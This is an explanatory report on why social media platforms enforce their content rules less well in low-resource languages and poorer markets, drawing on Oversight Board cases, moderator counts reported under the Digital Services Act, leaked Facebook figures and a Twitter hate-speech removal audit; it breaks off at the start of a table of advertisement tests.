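# Weaker enforcement of platform content rules in low-resource languages and outside the richest markets

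## How does content moderation work, and what does weaker enforcement mean?

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing, hiding or labelling them. Every large social media company, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, does this with a mixture of software and paid staff. The American companies mostly write one set of rules for the whole world but enforce it unevenly. In many languages, and in many countries of the Global South (a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East), they leave up more posts that break the rules, take down more posts that do not, or both.

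"Weaker enforcement" can refer to the resources a company gives a language (moderators, money and data for training software), how accurate its tools are in that language, or what it actually removes. Resources affect accuracy, and accuracy affects removals, but improving one doesn't always improve the next. A company with an accurate tool can set it so cautiously that it removes very little, and a company that hires more moderators can still send them the wrong posts.

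### One post, from rule to appeal

In December 2023 a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two bleeding, frightened men. Bystanders question them in Igbo, one of the country's major languages, and one of the men gives his name and says, apparently under duress, that people beat him for having sex with another man. The user's English caption called it "funny" that both men were married. Nigerian law criminalises same-sex relationships. The post passed through nearly every stage of the moderation process at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, yet it stayed up for about five months and drew more than 3.6 million views. The Oversight Board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* (2024) reconstructs how it stayed up that long. The Board is an independent body that rules on appeals against Meta's decisions.

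That process starts with a written rule. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found that US companies typically apply the same policies to all users, with temporary exceptions for elections and crises. TikTok tailors some rules to each region, particularly on cultural matters. The Nigerian video broke four of Facebook's rules. One bans exposing the identity of anyone alleged to belong to an "outing-risk group", but the public text did not define the term. Only Meta's internal guidance listed gay people in countries where exposure could endanger them.

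Language matters even when platforms write guidance for their moderators. In 2021, after Facebook wrongly removed a political post in Burmese, the Oversight Board asked Meta to provide its internal guidance in the languages in which moderators review. Meta told the Board in 2022 that the guidance existed only in English, to "ensure standardized global enforcement", and that all its moderators were fluent in English. It took no further action on the request. Translation can also make policies harder to apply. Former moderators of content in Quechua, a group of indigenous Andean languages, told Elswah and colleagues of numerous problems in applying a policy that had come to them from English by way of Spanish.

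Software usually examines a post next. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that uses the prediction to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human. The model is a classifier, which means it scores how likely a post is to break a rule. Both its training and its use depend on language. According to *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), reviewers first label sample posts as "abusive" or "not abusive", and the model learns to approximate their judgement. For a video, other software may first have to turn speech into text. Moderators' everyday decisions then go back into the training data, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. A language with few moderators therefore also yields few new labels.

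Platforms also match new uploads against digital fingerprints of material they have already banned. Matching an image or a video requires no knowledge of any language, but somebody must first have judged the original correctly. In the Nigerian case nobody had, and copies of the video stayed on Facebook until the Board pointed them out and Meta added the video to its matching bank.

Posts that software cannot settle go to moderators, people the platform pays, often through an outsourcing firm, to check posts against its rules. Meta orders their queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. It also lets software settle some user reports without human review. In *How review teams work*, Meta promises to send posts to reviewers with "the right subject matter and language expertise". To do that, it must identify the post's language.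 Ninety-two users reported the Nigerian video a total of 112 times. Meta's software classed the whole post as English based on its English caption and sent it to English-speaking reviewers. When the Board later asked about the case, Meta's staff at first misidentified the spoken language as Swahili.

Correct detection would have been of limited help, because Meta did not "support" Igbo for routine review. Meta's stated reason was low demand, though tens of millions of people speak the language. Posts in unsupported languages go to "language-agnostic" reviewers, who work across many languages and rely on machine translation. Meta's reply to the ruling, *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* (2024), describes an option to re-route posts that mix languages, in which a reviewer assesses the parts they understand and passes the rest on with notes. Meta also argued that a regional queue often works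 better than a language-agnostic one, because its reviewers know the local context even when they cannot understand the words.

A moderator typically reviews hundreds of posts a day and has seconds for each, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 moderation professionals. Two moderators reviewed the Nigerian video and left it up. A user appealed, and a third moderator agreed with the first two. Meta took the post down in May 2024, after the Board raised it with the company.

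Appeals against removal can also fail because too few reviewers speak the language. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2022, Facebook had removed an Urdu post that reported on the Taliban, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. The post then entered a queue Meta uses to catch its own wrongful removals. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue, the post did not rank as a priority, and nobody reviewed it.

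Meta is changing the balance between software and people in enforcement. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online. Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Covering a language does not guarantee accuracy in it. Users can still report posts and appeal decisions.

### Two kinds of error

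The Nigerian video is an example of under-enforcement, in which a platform leaves up a post that breaks its rules. The Urdu post is an example of wrongful removal, in which a platform takes down or restricts a post that doesn't break them. A classifier's recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags, so low recall means more under-enforcement. Its precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, so low precision means more wrongful removal, at least where the platform acts on flags automatically.

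Moderation in a single language can leave up too many posts that break the rules and also remove too many that don't. In an invented example, users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 3,000 break a rule. A good classifier catches 80% of those 3,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts. A poor one catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

| Invented example | Good classifier | Poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
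| Rule-breaking posts flagged | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 600 | 1,500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 997 | 4,985 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | about 71% | about 23% |
| Accuracy (share of all posts judged correctly) | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The poor tool misses two and a half times as many bad posts and wrongly flags five times as many harmless ones. Precision falls so steeply because rule-breaking posts are rare. The poor tool flags only half a percent of the 997,000 harmless posts, but that is about 5,000 posts, far more than the 1,500 it correctly flags by catching half of the 3,000 bad ones. Having people check every flag doesn't solve the problem. Moderators would have to read more than four flagged posts for each real violation, compared with about one and a half with the good tool, and languages with poor tools also tend to have few moderators.

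The bottom row shows how company statistics can mislead. Both tools are more than 99% accurate because nearly all posts are harmless, and leaving a harmless post up counts as a correct decision. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, cautions that a platform could advertise a classifier as "99% accurate" and mean accuracy, precision or recall. Another common figure can mislead in a similar way. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), for most kinds of violation, the company's technology finds over 90% of the content it removes or restricts before any user reports it. That percentage excludes the violations Meta missed. Suppose the poor classifier above removes its 1,500 bad posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 150. Technology then found 91% of everything removed, but 1,350 of the 3,000 bad posts are still up. The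 Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union law that makes large platforms assess the risks of their services and report on their moderation.

A platform chooses how confident a classifier must be before the system acts on a post. For any given classifier, a higher threshold means fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. Kayyali describes hate-speech systems that send a post to a person at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require "much higher confidence" before taking content down, and would wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations. Requiring higher confidence does little harm where the classifier is good, since it can be confident and right about most violations, but where the classifier is poor, it protects harmless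 posts at the expense of missing a great deal of abuse.

### What makes a language low-resource

Classifiers usually perform worst in low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text and little labelled data for training software, however many people speak them. The standard example is Tamil, which has about 80 million speakers, mainly in southern India and Sri Lanka, and ranks 17th in the world by number of speakers. Yet Bhatia and Elswah (2025), in *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, class it as low-resource even among Indian languages, behind Hindi and Bengali. Some of the reasons are political. Sri Lanka made Sinhala its only national language in 1956, which held back publishing in Tamil, and the burning of the Jaffna Library in 1981 destroyed some 97,000 volumes. As a result, Sri Lankan Tamil has fewer resources than other varieties of the language.

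Researchers do not agree on which languages count as "low-resource". Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 research papers that used the term and found no consistent definition. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, but papers also cited a shortage of linguists, missing software, poor access to devices and the exclusion of a language from schools and government. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) sets the cutoff at 0.1% of online content but notes that no universal cutoff exists. Mbengue (2026), in *In Data or Invisible*, found only one earlier scheme that used numbers to sort languages by digital coverage, and it counted annotated text collections and Wikipedia articles.

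A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to whether it is low-resource under any of these definitions. Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000. Nigatu and colleagues note that both are in the same class for available data, and that Cherokee has better digital support. English is the language of 49.7% of websites whose language is known, according to the web survey firm W3Techs (2026), but only about 16% of the world's people speak it. "Low-resource" is therefore best read as a rough position on a scale, and two studies that use the label may be describing quite different languages.

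The way people write online makes the shortage worse. People tend to post in spoken Tamil, which varies with region and education and often uses different words from the formal written language. Tamil also builds long words out of parts, so a single word can mean "an attempt of struggle at a mathematical institution", and many such words never appear in a dataset. Many users code-switch, mixing two or more languages in one message. For example, "konjam matter iruku" ("there is a bit of a problem") is Tamil with an English noun in the middle. Many also type Tamil in Latin letters because Tamil keyboards are hard to find. A classifier trained on formal prose in Tamil script has learned little that applies to such a message, and language-detection software may send it to the wrong queue, as happened with the Igbo video.

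Human moderators struggle with variation within a language too. Elswah and colleagues, who also studied the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, found that companies often have moderators from one country review posts from the whole region, in dialects other than their own, which leads to many errors.

### Language and country

Platforms can serve a user badly because of the language of a post or the country it comes from, and the remedies differ. Better software for moderating Igbo doesn't help a Nigerian who posts in English. Comparing languages within one country separates the effect of language from the effect of country. Some Andean users in a study by Elswah and colleagues chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that Quechua often went unmoderated.

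Comparing posts in the same language from different countries would isolate the country gap. English posts in Nigeria may be moderated less well than English posts in the United States. One plausible reason is that companies sometimes assign moderators English-language posts from anywhere in the world, whether or not they know the region, as Elswah and colleagues found. An outsider can miss the meaning of a slur, a politician's nickname or a local threat even when it is in plain English. This finding shows how companies assign work but does not measure how many more errors result.

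Comparing how platforms moderate images removes language almost entirely as a factor. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* discusses two AI-made or AI-altered nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta removed the American image and added it to its matching bank, treating news coverage as a sign that the woman had not consented. The Indian image had no such coverage and stayed up until the Board took the case. Neither image required translation to judge, though two images cannot establish a pattern.

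Language was only part of the problem in moderating the Nigerian video. The English caption mocked the men and claimed they were gay, and their injuries were visible, so English-speaking reviewers could have found much of what broke the rules without knowing Igbo. Meta's account suggests they checked the post against only one rule, which covers claims about a private person's sexuality and applies only when the person depicted reports the post. A reviewer who knew what being outed can lead to in Nigeria might have looked further.

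## How many moderators and how much money does each language get?

Only the companies have complete figures. Most of the public evidence on staffing comes from the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the European Union to state how many moderators they have for each of the EU's 24 official languages. The law does not require them to report the number for Igbo, Amharic or Tamil, or their spending on any language. The best-known evidence on spending is still a set of internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021.

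### Moderators in proportion to posts

In the reports that platforms released in April 2024, X listed 1,570 moderators for English, 25 for Spanish and one for Italian. YouTube listed 17,507 for English and 675 for Spanish. *Is There a Human in the Loop* (2024), by the Danish government's Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, compiles these figures. An English team should be bigger if users post more in English, so *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of moderators in each language with the amount people post in it.

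Tonneau and colleagues took moderator counts for six platforms (YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn) from reports covering summer 2023 to autumn 2024. They averaged the counts across reports and assumed a platform had no moderators for any EU language it did not mention. Platforms do not publish how much users post in each language, so the researchers estimated it, but only for X and YouTube. For X they used 375 million tweets, nearly everything posted on one day in September 2022. For YouTube they used a random sample of about 26,000 videos. They identified the language of each item with software, whose confidence scores they corrected against labels from native speakers. They also resampled the data 1,000 times to estimate how much the results varied by chance.

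The last step compares each language's staffing with that of English. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Invented example | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 100 | 12 | 1 |
| Posts per day | 10 million | 4 million | 50,000 |
| Moderators per million daily posts | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Allocation relative to English | 100% | 30% | 200% |

Language A has 12% as many moderators as English but 40% as many posts, so it has 30% as many moderators per post. Language B has twice as many moderators per post as English, but it has only one moderator, who can't work around the clock.

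Relative to the number of posts, X had 7% as many moderators for Spanish and Arabic as for English, and 9% as many for Portuguese. Across the languages that Tonneau and colleagues class as mainly spoken in the Global South, the average was 7.5% of the English level on X and 55% on YouTube. X had 27 moderators for every million English posts a day, according to The Media Leader's account of the study, *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, so Spanish and Arabic had about two per million. The researchers caution that even the English figure "tells us little about whether this level of staffing is sufficient".

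On X, only German and Bulgarian had more moderators than English relative to how much users posted. X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, although users posted 78 times as much in Italian.

About 16 million EU users of X, 14% of its users there, live in countries where the platform had no moderator for the national language. The figure was 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. These estimates are based on where users live, not the language each person writes in, so they don't show how many people post in a language without moderators. Tonneau and colleagues also found that in countries where X did not cover an official language, that language made up 31% of tweets on average, so most tweets there were in other languages, which X may well have covered. Still, X offered its interface in Greek, Czech and Romanian without any moderator dedicated to those languages.

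YouTube had proportionally more moderators for most of the European languages it covered than for English, with Spanish and Portuguese as the notable exceptions. Unlike Polish or Danish, these two languages have most of their speakers outside Europe, mainly in Latin America, and the study's results suggest that YouTube underinvests in those audiences. Part of the European advantage may also be due to size, because a platform that wants at least a small team for every language will have proportionally more moderators wherever few people post.

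The ratios for X seem more reliable than those for YouTube. A language that accounts for one in a thousand YouTube videos would appear only about 26 times in a sample of 26,000, so estimates for small languages will be rough. The X ratios combine tweets from 2022 with moderator counts from 2023 and 2024, but what people post would have to change enormously to explain a gap of more than ten to one. Neither set of ratios accounts for how much moderation each language needs. If one language has twice as much abuse per million posts as another, the same number of moderators per post will leave it worse protected.

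### The newest counts

Meta's recent numbers are the easiest to follow over time. Its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists reviewers by language for the first half of 2025, for Facebook and Instagram combined. The table below shows some of these counts alongside those from April 2024. It also shows Facebook users per reviewer, calculated by dividing the number of users in each language's main EU country by the 2025 count.

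| Language | Reviewers, April 2024 report | Reviewers, first half of 2025 | Facebook users in main EU country | Users per reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 45 | 2,154 | 7.8 million | 3,600 |
| Spanish | 147 | 3,045 | 27.1 million | 8,900 |
| Croatian | 19 | 56 | 2.3 million | 41,000 |
| German | 223 | 635 | 32.9 million | 52,000 |
| Italian | 164 | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 |
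| Polish | 66 | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 |
| Danish | 6 | 23 | 4.4 million | 191,000 |
| Latvian | 2 | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 |

Meta says that for languages widely spoken outside the EU, such as Spanish and Portuguese, it has teams "that provide global coverage", so many of the reviewers in the first two rows presumably spend much of their time on posts from Brazil, Mexico or Argentina. Portugal is therefore almost certainly not the best-moderated country in Europe, even though the counts alone would rank it first. The 48-fold rise in Portuguese-language reviewers in little over a year looks much more like a change in who gets counted than like hiring. The counts for most other languages rose too, and the two reports do not show how much of that was hiring.

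This matters for the workforce study as well. If a platform counts only the Spanish speakers who handle European posts, and researchers divide that number by all the Spanish posts in the world, Spanish will look worse staffed than it is. This is unlikely to explain the result for X, but it is harder to rule out for YouTube. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* quotes X as saying that the 1,849 moderators in one of its reports are "not specifically designated to only work on EU matters".

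The rows for languages spoken mostly within Europe are easier to compare fairly, but the number of Facebook users per reviewer still varies about ninefold among them, from Croatian to Latvian. Three Latvian reviewers each working 40 hours a week could cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours. Maltese had one reviewer, and Irish had none, down from 39 a year earlier. The loss of Irish reviewers probably matters less than a similar loss would in Latvia, because nearly everyone who posts in Irish also reads English.

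Meta's total has since fallen. Its counts by language for the first half of 2025 add up to 7,932 EU moderators, two thirds of them for Spanish and Portuguese. According to Social Media Today, the company reported about 7,700 in March 2026, when its latest available figures were for the second half of 2025, and about 5,900 in its report on the first half of 2026. The totals do not show which languages lost moderators.

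The transparency reports on the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common European Commission template meant to make platforms comparable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited the reports of eight platforms and found that the staffing figures still need a good deal of interpretation. X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Meta counted all of its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. TikTok labelled seven languages with country codes, so Irish, for example, appeared as Ireland. YouTube added 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do.

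### What a head count leaves out

A moderator who speaks three languages may appear three times in a platform's figures. The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy pointed out in 2024 that platforms did not report how many people they had counted more than once, or how many hours a person must work in a language to be counted. YouTube counted anyone who had reviewed at least ten videos in a language in six months. Its 18 Danish moderators could therefore be full-time specialists or people who reviewed only ten Danish videos each in that time.

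Some platforms also have staff who aren't included in the language counts and may do a large part of the work. Meta has about 4,600 language-agnostic reviewers worldwide, who also handle EU posts. Meta says they review content such as nudity, which generally contains no language. Reviewers may not need to know the language to judge a photograph, but language-agnostic reviewers also get posts in unsupported languages such as Igbo.

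The reports list moderators as proficient in a language but don't show how well they understand slang, insults or political references. Listing Arabic as a single language can also hide the dialect mismatch that Elswah and colleagues found in North Africa.

The largest omission is geographical. The European reports give counts for only 24 of the 80 or so languages that Meta's teams review, and most platforms in the study by Tonneau and colleagues also gave counts only for EU languages. Spanish and Portuguese are included because Spain and Portugal are in the EU, but both are among the largest languages on the internet, and neither is low-resource in any usual sense. X's 7% allocation for Spanish is therefore weak evidence about Hausa or Burmese. Those languages probably do no better, but no published count shows how they do.

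### Facebook's internal figures on money

The most repeated spending figure is that 87% of Facebook's budget against misinformation went to the United States. It comes from two newspaper stories in 2021, both based on Haugen's documents, and it measures working time. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's employees and contractors had spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling or removing false or misleading posts, only 13% of them on content from outside the United States. In October, The New York Times reported that 87% of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. North Americans made up about 10% of Facebook's daily users.

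Thirteen percent of 3.2 million hours is the work of about 200 full-time people covering all countries but one, assuming each person works roughly 2,000 hours a year.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told The New York Times that the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's outside fact-checking partners, most of whom were based in other countries. That is a fair objection to using the 87% as a measure of everything Facebook did about misinformation. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about Facebook's own staff, because fact-checkers rate claims as true or false and do not decide whether a post is a threat or an ethnic slur. The 87% also covers only misinformation, in a year with an American presidential election and a pandemic, so it does not show how Facebook divided its spending on hate speech or violence.

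A second set of documents, described by the journalist Casey Newton in The Verge in October 2021, showed how Facebook staff had sorted countries into tiers for election protection at the end of 2019. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, with "war rooms" for monitoring the platform continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy came next, with somewhat less, and 22 more countries made up the tier below them. The rest of the world was in the lowest tier, where Facebook would act on election material only if moderators passed it up to headquarters.

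Facebook replied that it reviewed its priorities every six months, based on the risk of offline violence, and that it had native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages. A company with a limited number of specialists has to rank places somehow, and putting those at greatest risk first is defensible. The problem is how little remained for the lowest tier, especially if nobody there could read the language well enough to notice what needed to be escalated.

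A country's high rank did not guarantee much support for all of its languages either. India was in the top tier, yet The New York Times reported that Facebook had trained its detection software in only five of the country's 22 officially recognised languages. The company said it had human reviewers for some of the others.

The hours are from 2020 and the tiers from 2019, and Meta has reorganised its moderation more than once since then. The documents are good evidence of Meta's priorities at the time, but a poor guide to what any platform spends today.

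### The outsourced review hubs

Outside vendors, not the platforms, employ most of the moderators in these counts. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants*, published in 2020, put the number reviewing Facebook and Instagram at 15,000, "the overwhelming majority of them employed by third-party vendors". About 10,000 people reviewed YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 reviewed Twitter (now X). The New York Times reported in 2021 that Facebook was paying Accenture, one of the biggest vendors, about $500 million a year for this work.

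Firms often moderate many smaller languages from a single office. The best-known example was in Nairobi, where the outsourcing company Sama began reviewing Facebook posts from much of sub-Saharan Africa in 2019. It recruited speakers of the region's languages from several countries and brought them to Kenya. When TIME investigated the office in February 2022, nearly 200 people worked there, and some took home as little as $1.50 an hour. The office had about 260 moderators by January 2023. Meta had 164 moderators for Italian alone in the April 2024 counts.

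In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content, cut those jobs and concentrate on labelling data for computer vision. Meta gave the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg company that already moderated for TikTok in Africa. Majorel seems to have gained little of the Sama moderators' experience. Former Sama moderators alleged in a Kenyan court case that Majorel rejected them because they had worked for Sama.

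Majorel later became part of the French outsourcing group Teleperformance. In April 2025 The Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that it was running a moderation centre for Meta in Accra, Ghana, with about 150 moderators.

Hubs in richer countries close as well. In the same month, a Barcelona contractor owned by the Canadian firm Telus prepared to cut about 2,000 jobs after Meta ended its contract there. But a platform can replace the moderators it loses there more easily, because it can find Spanish speakers in dozens of cities with an existing outsourcing industry. When it moves its African work from Nairobi to Accra, it has to find people in West Africa who read Amharic, Somali or Tigrinya, or persuade readers of those languages to move there.

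## How much rule-breaking content is removed in each language and country?

A language with few moderators might still get decent protection if software does most of the moderation, or if its users post little that breaks the rules. To measure removal, researchers must first find rule-breaking posts, including those the platform missed, and then check which ones disappear. Platforms do not report removal rates by language. Tonneau and colleagues, who carried out the workforce study, calculated them for hate speech on Twitter (now X) in a 2026 audit. The public evidence on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok is more limited. Campaigners have submitted rule-breaking advertisements to see which are approved, and documents leaked from Facebook in 2021 contain some internal estimates.

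### Hateful tweets in eight languages

The tweets come from one day in September 2022, the same day the researchers used to estimate how much people post in each language. They collected 45,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 45,000 from each of four countries where English was the main language on Twitter, for a total of 540,000. The removal rates below come from the two thirds of each set that were sampled at random. The remaining third over-represents tweets that quickly drew likes, replies and retweets.

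Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the majority label was used. An insult counted as hateful only if it attacked a protected group, such as a religion or a nationality. In February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, the researchers checked which were still available. They counted a tweet as gone if Twitter had suspended the account or if the individual tweet had disappeared. Twitter's data do not show whether the platform or the author deleted an individual tweet, so the share of tweets that were gone is the most Twitter can have removed in that time, and the share lost to account suspensions is the least.

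| Random sample of 30,000 tweets | Hateful tweets | Gone after five months | Share gone | Gone through account suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 17 | 22% | 10 |
| English | 58 | 15 | 26% | 7 |
| French | 181 | 36 | 20% | 17 |
| German | 74 | 12 | 16% | 7 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 9 | 24% | 6 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 3 | 9% | 1 |
| Spanish | 97 | 17 | 18% | 6 |
| Turkish | 151 | 35 | 23% | 7 |
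| **All eight languages** | **706** | **144** | **20%** | **61** |
| United States | 52 | 8 | 15% | 5 |
| India | 167 | 32 | 19% | 20 |
| Kenya | 59 | 6 | 10% | 3 |
| Nigeria | 51 | 4 | 8% | 1 |

About 80% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages were still up. Threats and calls for violence disappeared at about the same rate as the rest (12 of 60, or 20%). Tweets that all three labellers had called hateful were no more likely to disappear than those that only one had, so disagreement over borderline cases doesn't explain the low rate. The data exclude anything Twitter removed in the roughly ten minutes before each tweet was collected. But Twitter probably removed little that quickly, since the researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine extremely explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all Jews, and found five genuine examples that were still up after those ten minutes.

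English has the highest removal rate and Portuguese the lowest, but the Portuguese rate is based on only three removals. Two more would have raised it to 16%, the same as German. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 24% for Portuguese and 16% to 38% for English, so the true rates could be the same.

The researchers also tested all the languages together to see whether being hateful adds more to a tweet's chance of disappearing in some languages than in others, after adjusting for factors such as the account's age and number of followers. The result was p = 0.15, meaning that if there were no real differences between languages, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time. Across the four countries, the figure was p = 0.09. Neither result is statistically significant by the conventional threshold of p below 0.05.

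These results do not prove that Twitter treated the languages equally. Each sample contained so few hateful tweets that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 to 26 percentage points between English and another language, and 16 to 18 points between the United States and another country. If Twitter removed 25% of hateful tweets in one language and 12% in another, the audit would probably miss the difference.

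Some of the other tests suggest differences. When the researchers also controlled for scams and adult content, which they could do for only a third of the tweets, the test for differences across languages gave p = 0.034. The extra risk of suspension for people who posted hate also varied significantly by language and by country. But no single language or country stood out once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

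Similar percentages can also come from very different kinds of enforcement. In Arabic, 22% of hateful tweets were gone, not far below the English figure. But Twitter had suspended only 9 of the 75 Arabic accounts that posted hate (12%), compared with 27% of the other accounts in the Arabic sample. Turkish shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Much of this enforcement probably targeted pornography and spam. Of 545 Turkish tweets with adult content, 395 were gone (72%), compared with 29 of 96 in English (30%).

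In Turkish, Twitter seems to have acted against adult content much more aggressively than in English while leaving most hateful tweets alone, so it was not simply less active outside English. Across all eight languages, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones.

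People post more hate in some languages than in others, so users of those languages would see more of it even if platforms removed the same share in every language. About 0.6% of French tweets and 0.5% of Turkish ones were hateful, compared with 0.19% in English and 0.11% in Portuguese. The researchers estimate that someone who reads 200 tweets a day would see more than one hateful tweet a day in French and about one every five days in Portuguese.

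All eight languages are fairly well resourced. The audit covered only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset, so it provides no evidence about Amharic, Burmese or Hausa.

### The same language in four countries

The samples from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were meant to compare countries while keeping the language the same. In Kenya and Nigeria combined, 10 of 110 hateful tweets (9%) were gone, compared with 15% in the United States. This difference would be consistent with Twitter neglecting poorer markets, but India had a higher rate than the United States, and all these numbers are small. The researchers also had to infer each user's country from their profile location, which worked for only about a quarter of users.

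The gap is much wider for scams, such as fake offers and attempts to steal passwords. The researchers had labels for scams on a third of each random sample.

| Country | Scam tweets | Gone after five months | Share gone | Agreement between labellers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 27 | 90% | 0.25 |
| India | 66 | 15 | 23% | 0.62 |
| Kenya | 63 | 19 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Nigeria | 33 | 12 | 36% | 0.15 |

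A difference between 90% and at most 36% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Unreliable labels are a bigger concern, because agreement between labellers, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was low everywhere except India. If labellers in Nigeria marked many harmless promotions as scams, Twitter would have been right to leave those up, and its measured removal rate there would be too low. Labelling errors are a less convincing explanation for India, where the labels were the most consistent and the removal rate was the lowest.

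The 90% removal rate for American scams may also partly reflect luck. In the eight-language sample, nearly all the scam tweets that disappeared did so because Twitter suspended the account. If one network of fake accounts posted many of the 30 American scams, Twitter could have removed most of them in a single sweep. The scam figures are still the best sign in the audit that Twitter protected American users better than others, but I would want a larger sample with better labels before relying on the size of the gap.

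The audit mostly reflects Twitter's old management, because Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, about a month after people posted these tweets. In 2023 the new owners dropped the rules on election and crisis misinformation, according to Tech Policy Press, but left the core definition of hate speech essentially unchanged. That year researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported 300 hateful posts to X through its official tools, and 259 (86%) were still up a week later. The group picked the posts itself, three from each of 100 accounts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the audit's 80%.

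### What the reported staff could have reviewed

Tonneau and colleagues also simulated how much hate X's moderators could have stopped if they had worked as efficiently as possible. In the simulation, the best publicly available classifier for each language scores every tweet. The system then ranks the tweets by that score and by how much attention they are attracting, and moderators work down the list from the top. The number of tweets they can review in a day is:

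moderators × tweets reviewed per hour × hours worked ÷ reviewers per tweet

The researchers assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and that three moderators review each tweet. They took the number of moderators from X's European report for August to October 2023 and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech, because hate speech made up that share of X's manual moderation decisions in 2024.

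If 31% of X's 25 Spanish-language moderators worked on hate speech, those roughly eight people could review about 2,100 tweets a day under the same assumptions. The audit's figures imply that users posted about 12 million original tweets in Spanish on the day studied, of which some 39,000 were hateful. Even if software showed the moderators only hateful tweets, they could catch about 5% of them.

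With the staffing X reported for six languages, moderators would have prevented about 24.5% of exposure to hate, on average. Nearly all of the benefit would have been in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have gone almost unmoderated.

Exposure here means the likes, replies and other interactions that hateful tweets drew in their first ten minutes. Two thirds of hateful tweets drew none at all, and 11% of them drew 80% of the total. That makes it far cheaper to stop most of the exposure than to find most of the tweets:

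| Goal, with three reviewers per tweet | Moderator positions | Yearly cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate in all eight languages | 21,665 | 7.9% (about $400 million) |
| Prevent 80% of exposure in English only | about 1,100 | 1.3% (about $66 million) |
| Review 80% of all hateful tweets in all eight languages | 26,654 | 16.6% (about $840 million) |

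English needs only about one in twenty of the moderator positions in the first row. Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total because the classifiers rank hateful tweets less well in those languages, so moderators have to read much further down the list to find them. Poor classifiers therefore make moderation in a language more expensive, even where wages are low. The researchers assumed wages of $4.53 an hour for Arabic and $20 for English.

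The most important assumption is the number of reviewers per tweet. With one reviewer instead of three, and each working twice as fast, the cost for all eight languages falls from 7.9% of revenue to 1.3%. Other assumptions make the task look easier than it would be. Moderators in the simulation always decide correctly and act before a tweet spreads, and the costs leave out managers, training and offices. The simulation also combines tweets from 2022 with staff numbers from 2023, after the new owners had cut jobs, so Twitter probably had more moderators when people posted the tweets.

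### Tests with advertisements

Platforms review advertisements before they run, so outsiders can easily test how well they enforce their rules. Global Witness, an international campaign group, writes and submits ads that clearly break a platform's rules, notes which ones the platform approves, and withdraws them before anyone sees them. In 2022 it ran ten such tests with various partners. The table shows most of the results for Facebook.

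| Country | Language | Content | Ads submitted | Ads approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Burmese | Hate speech, incitement to violence | 8 | 8 |
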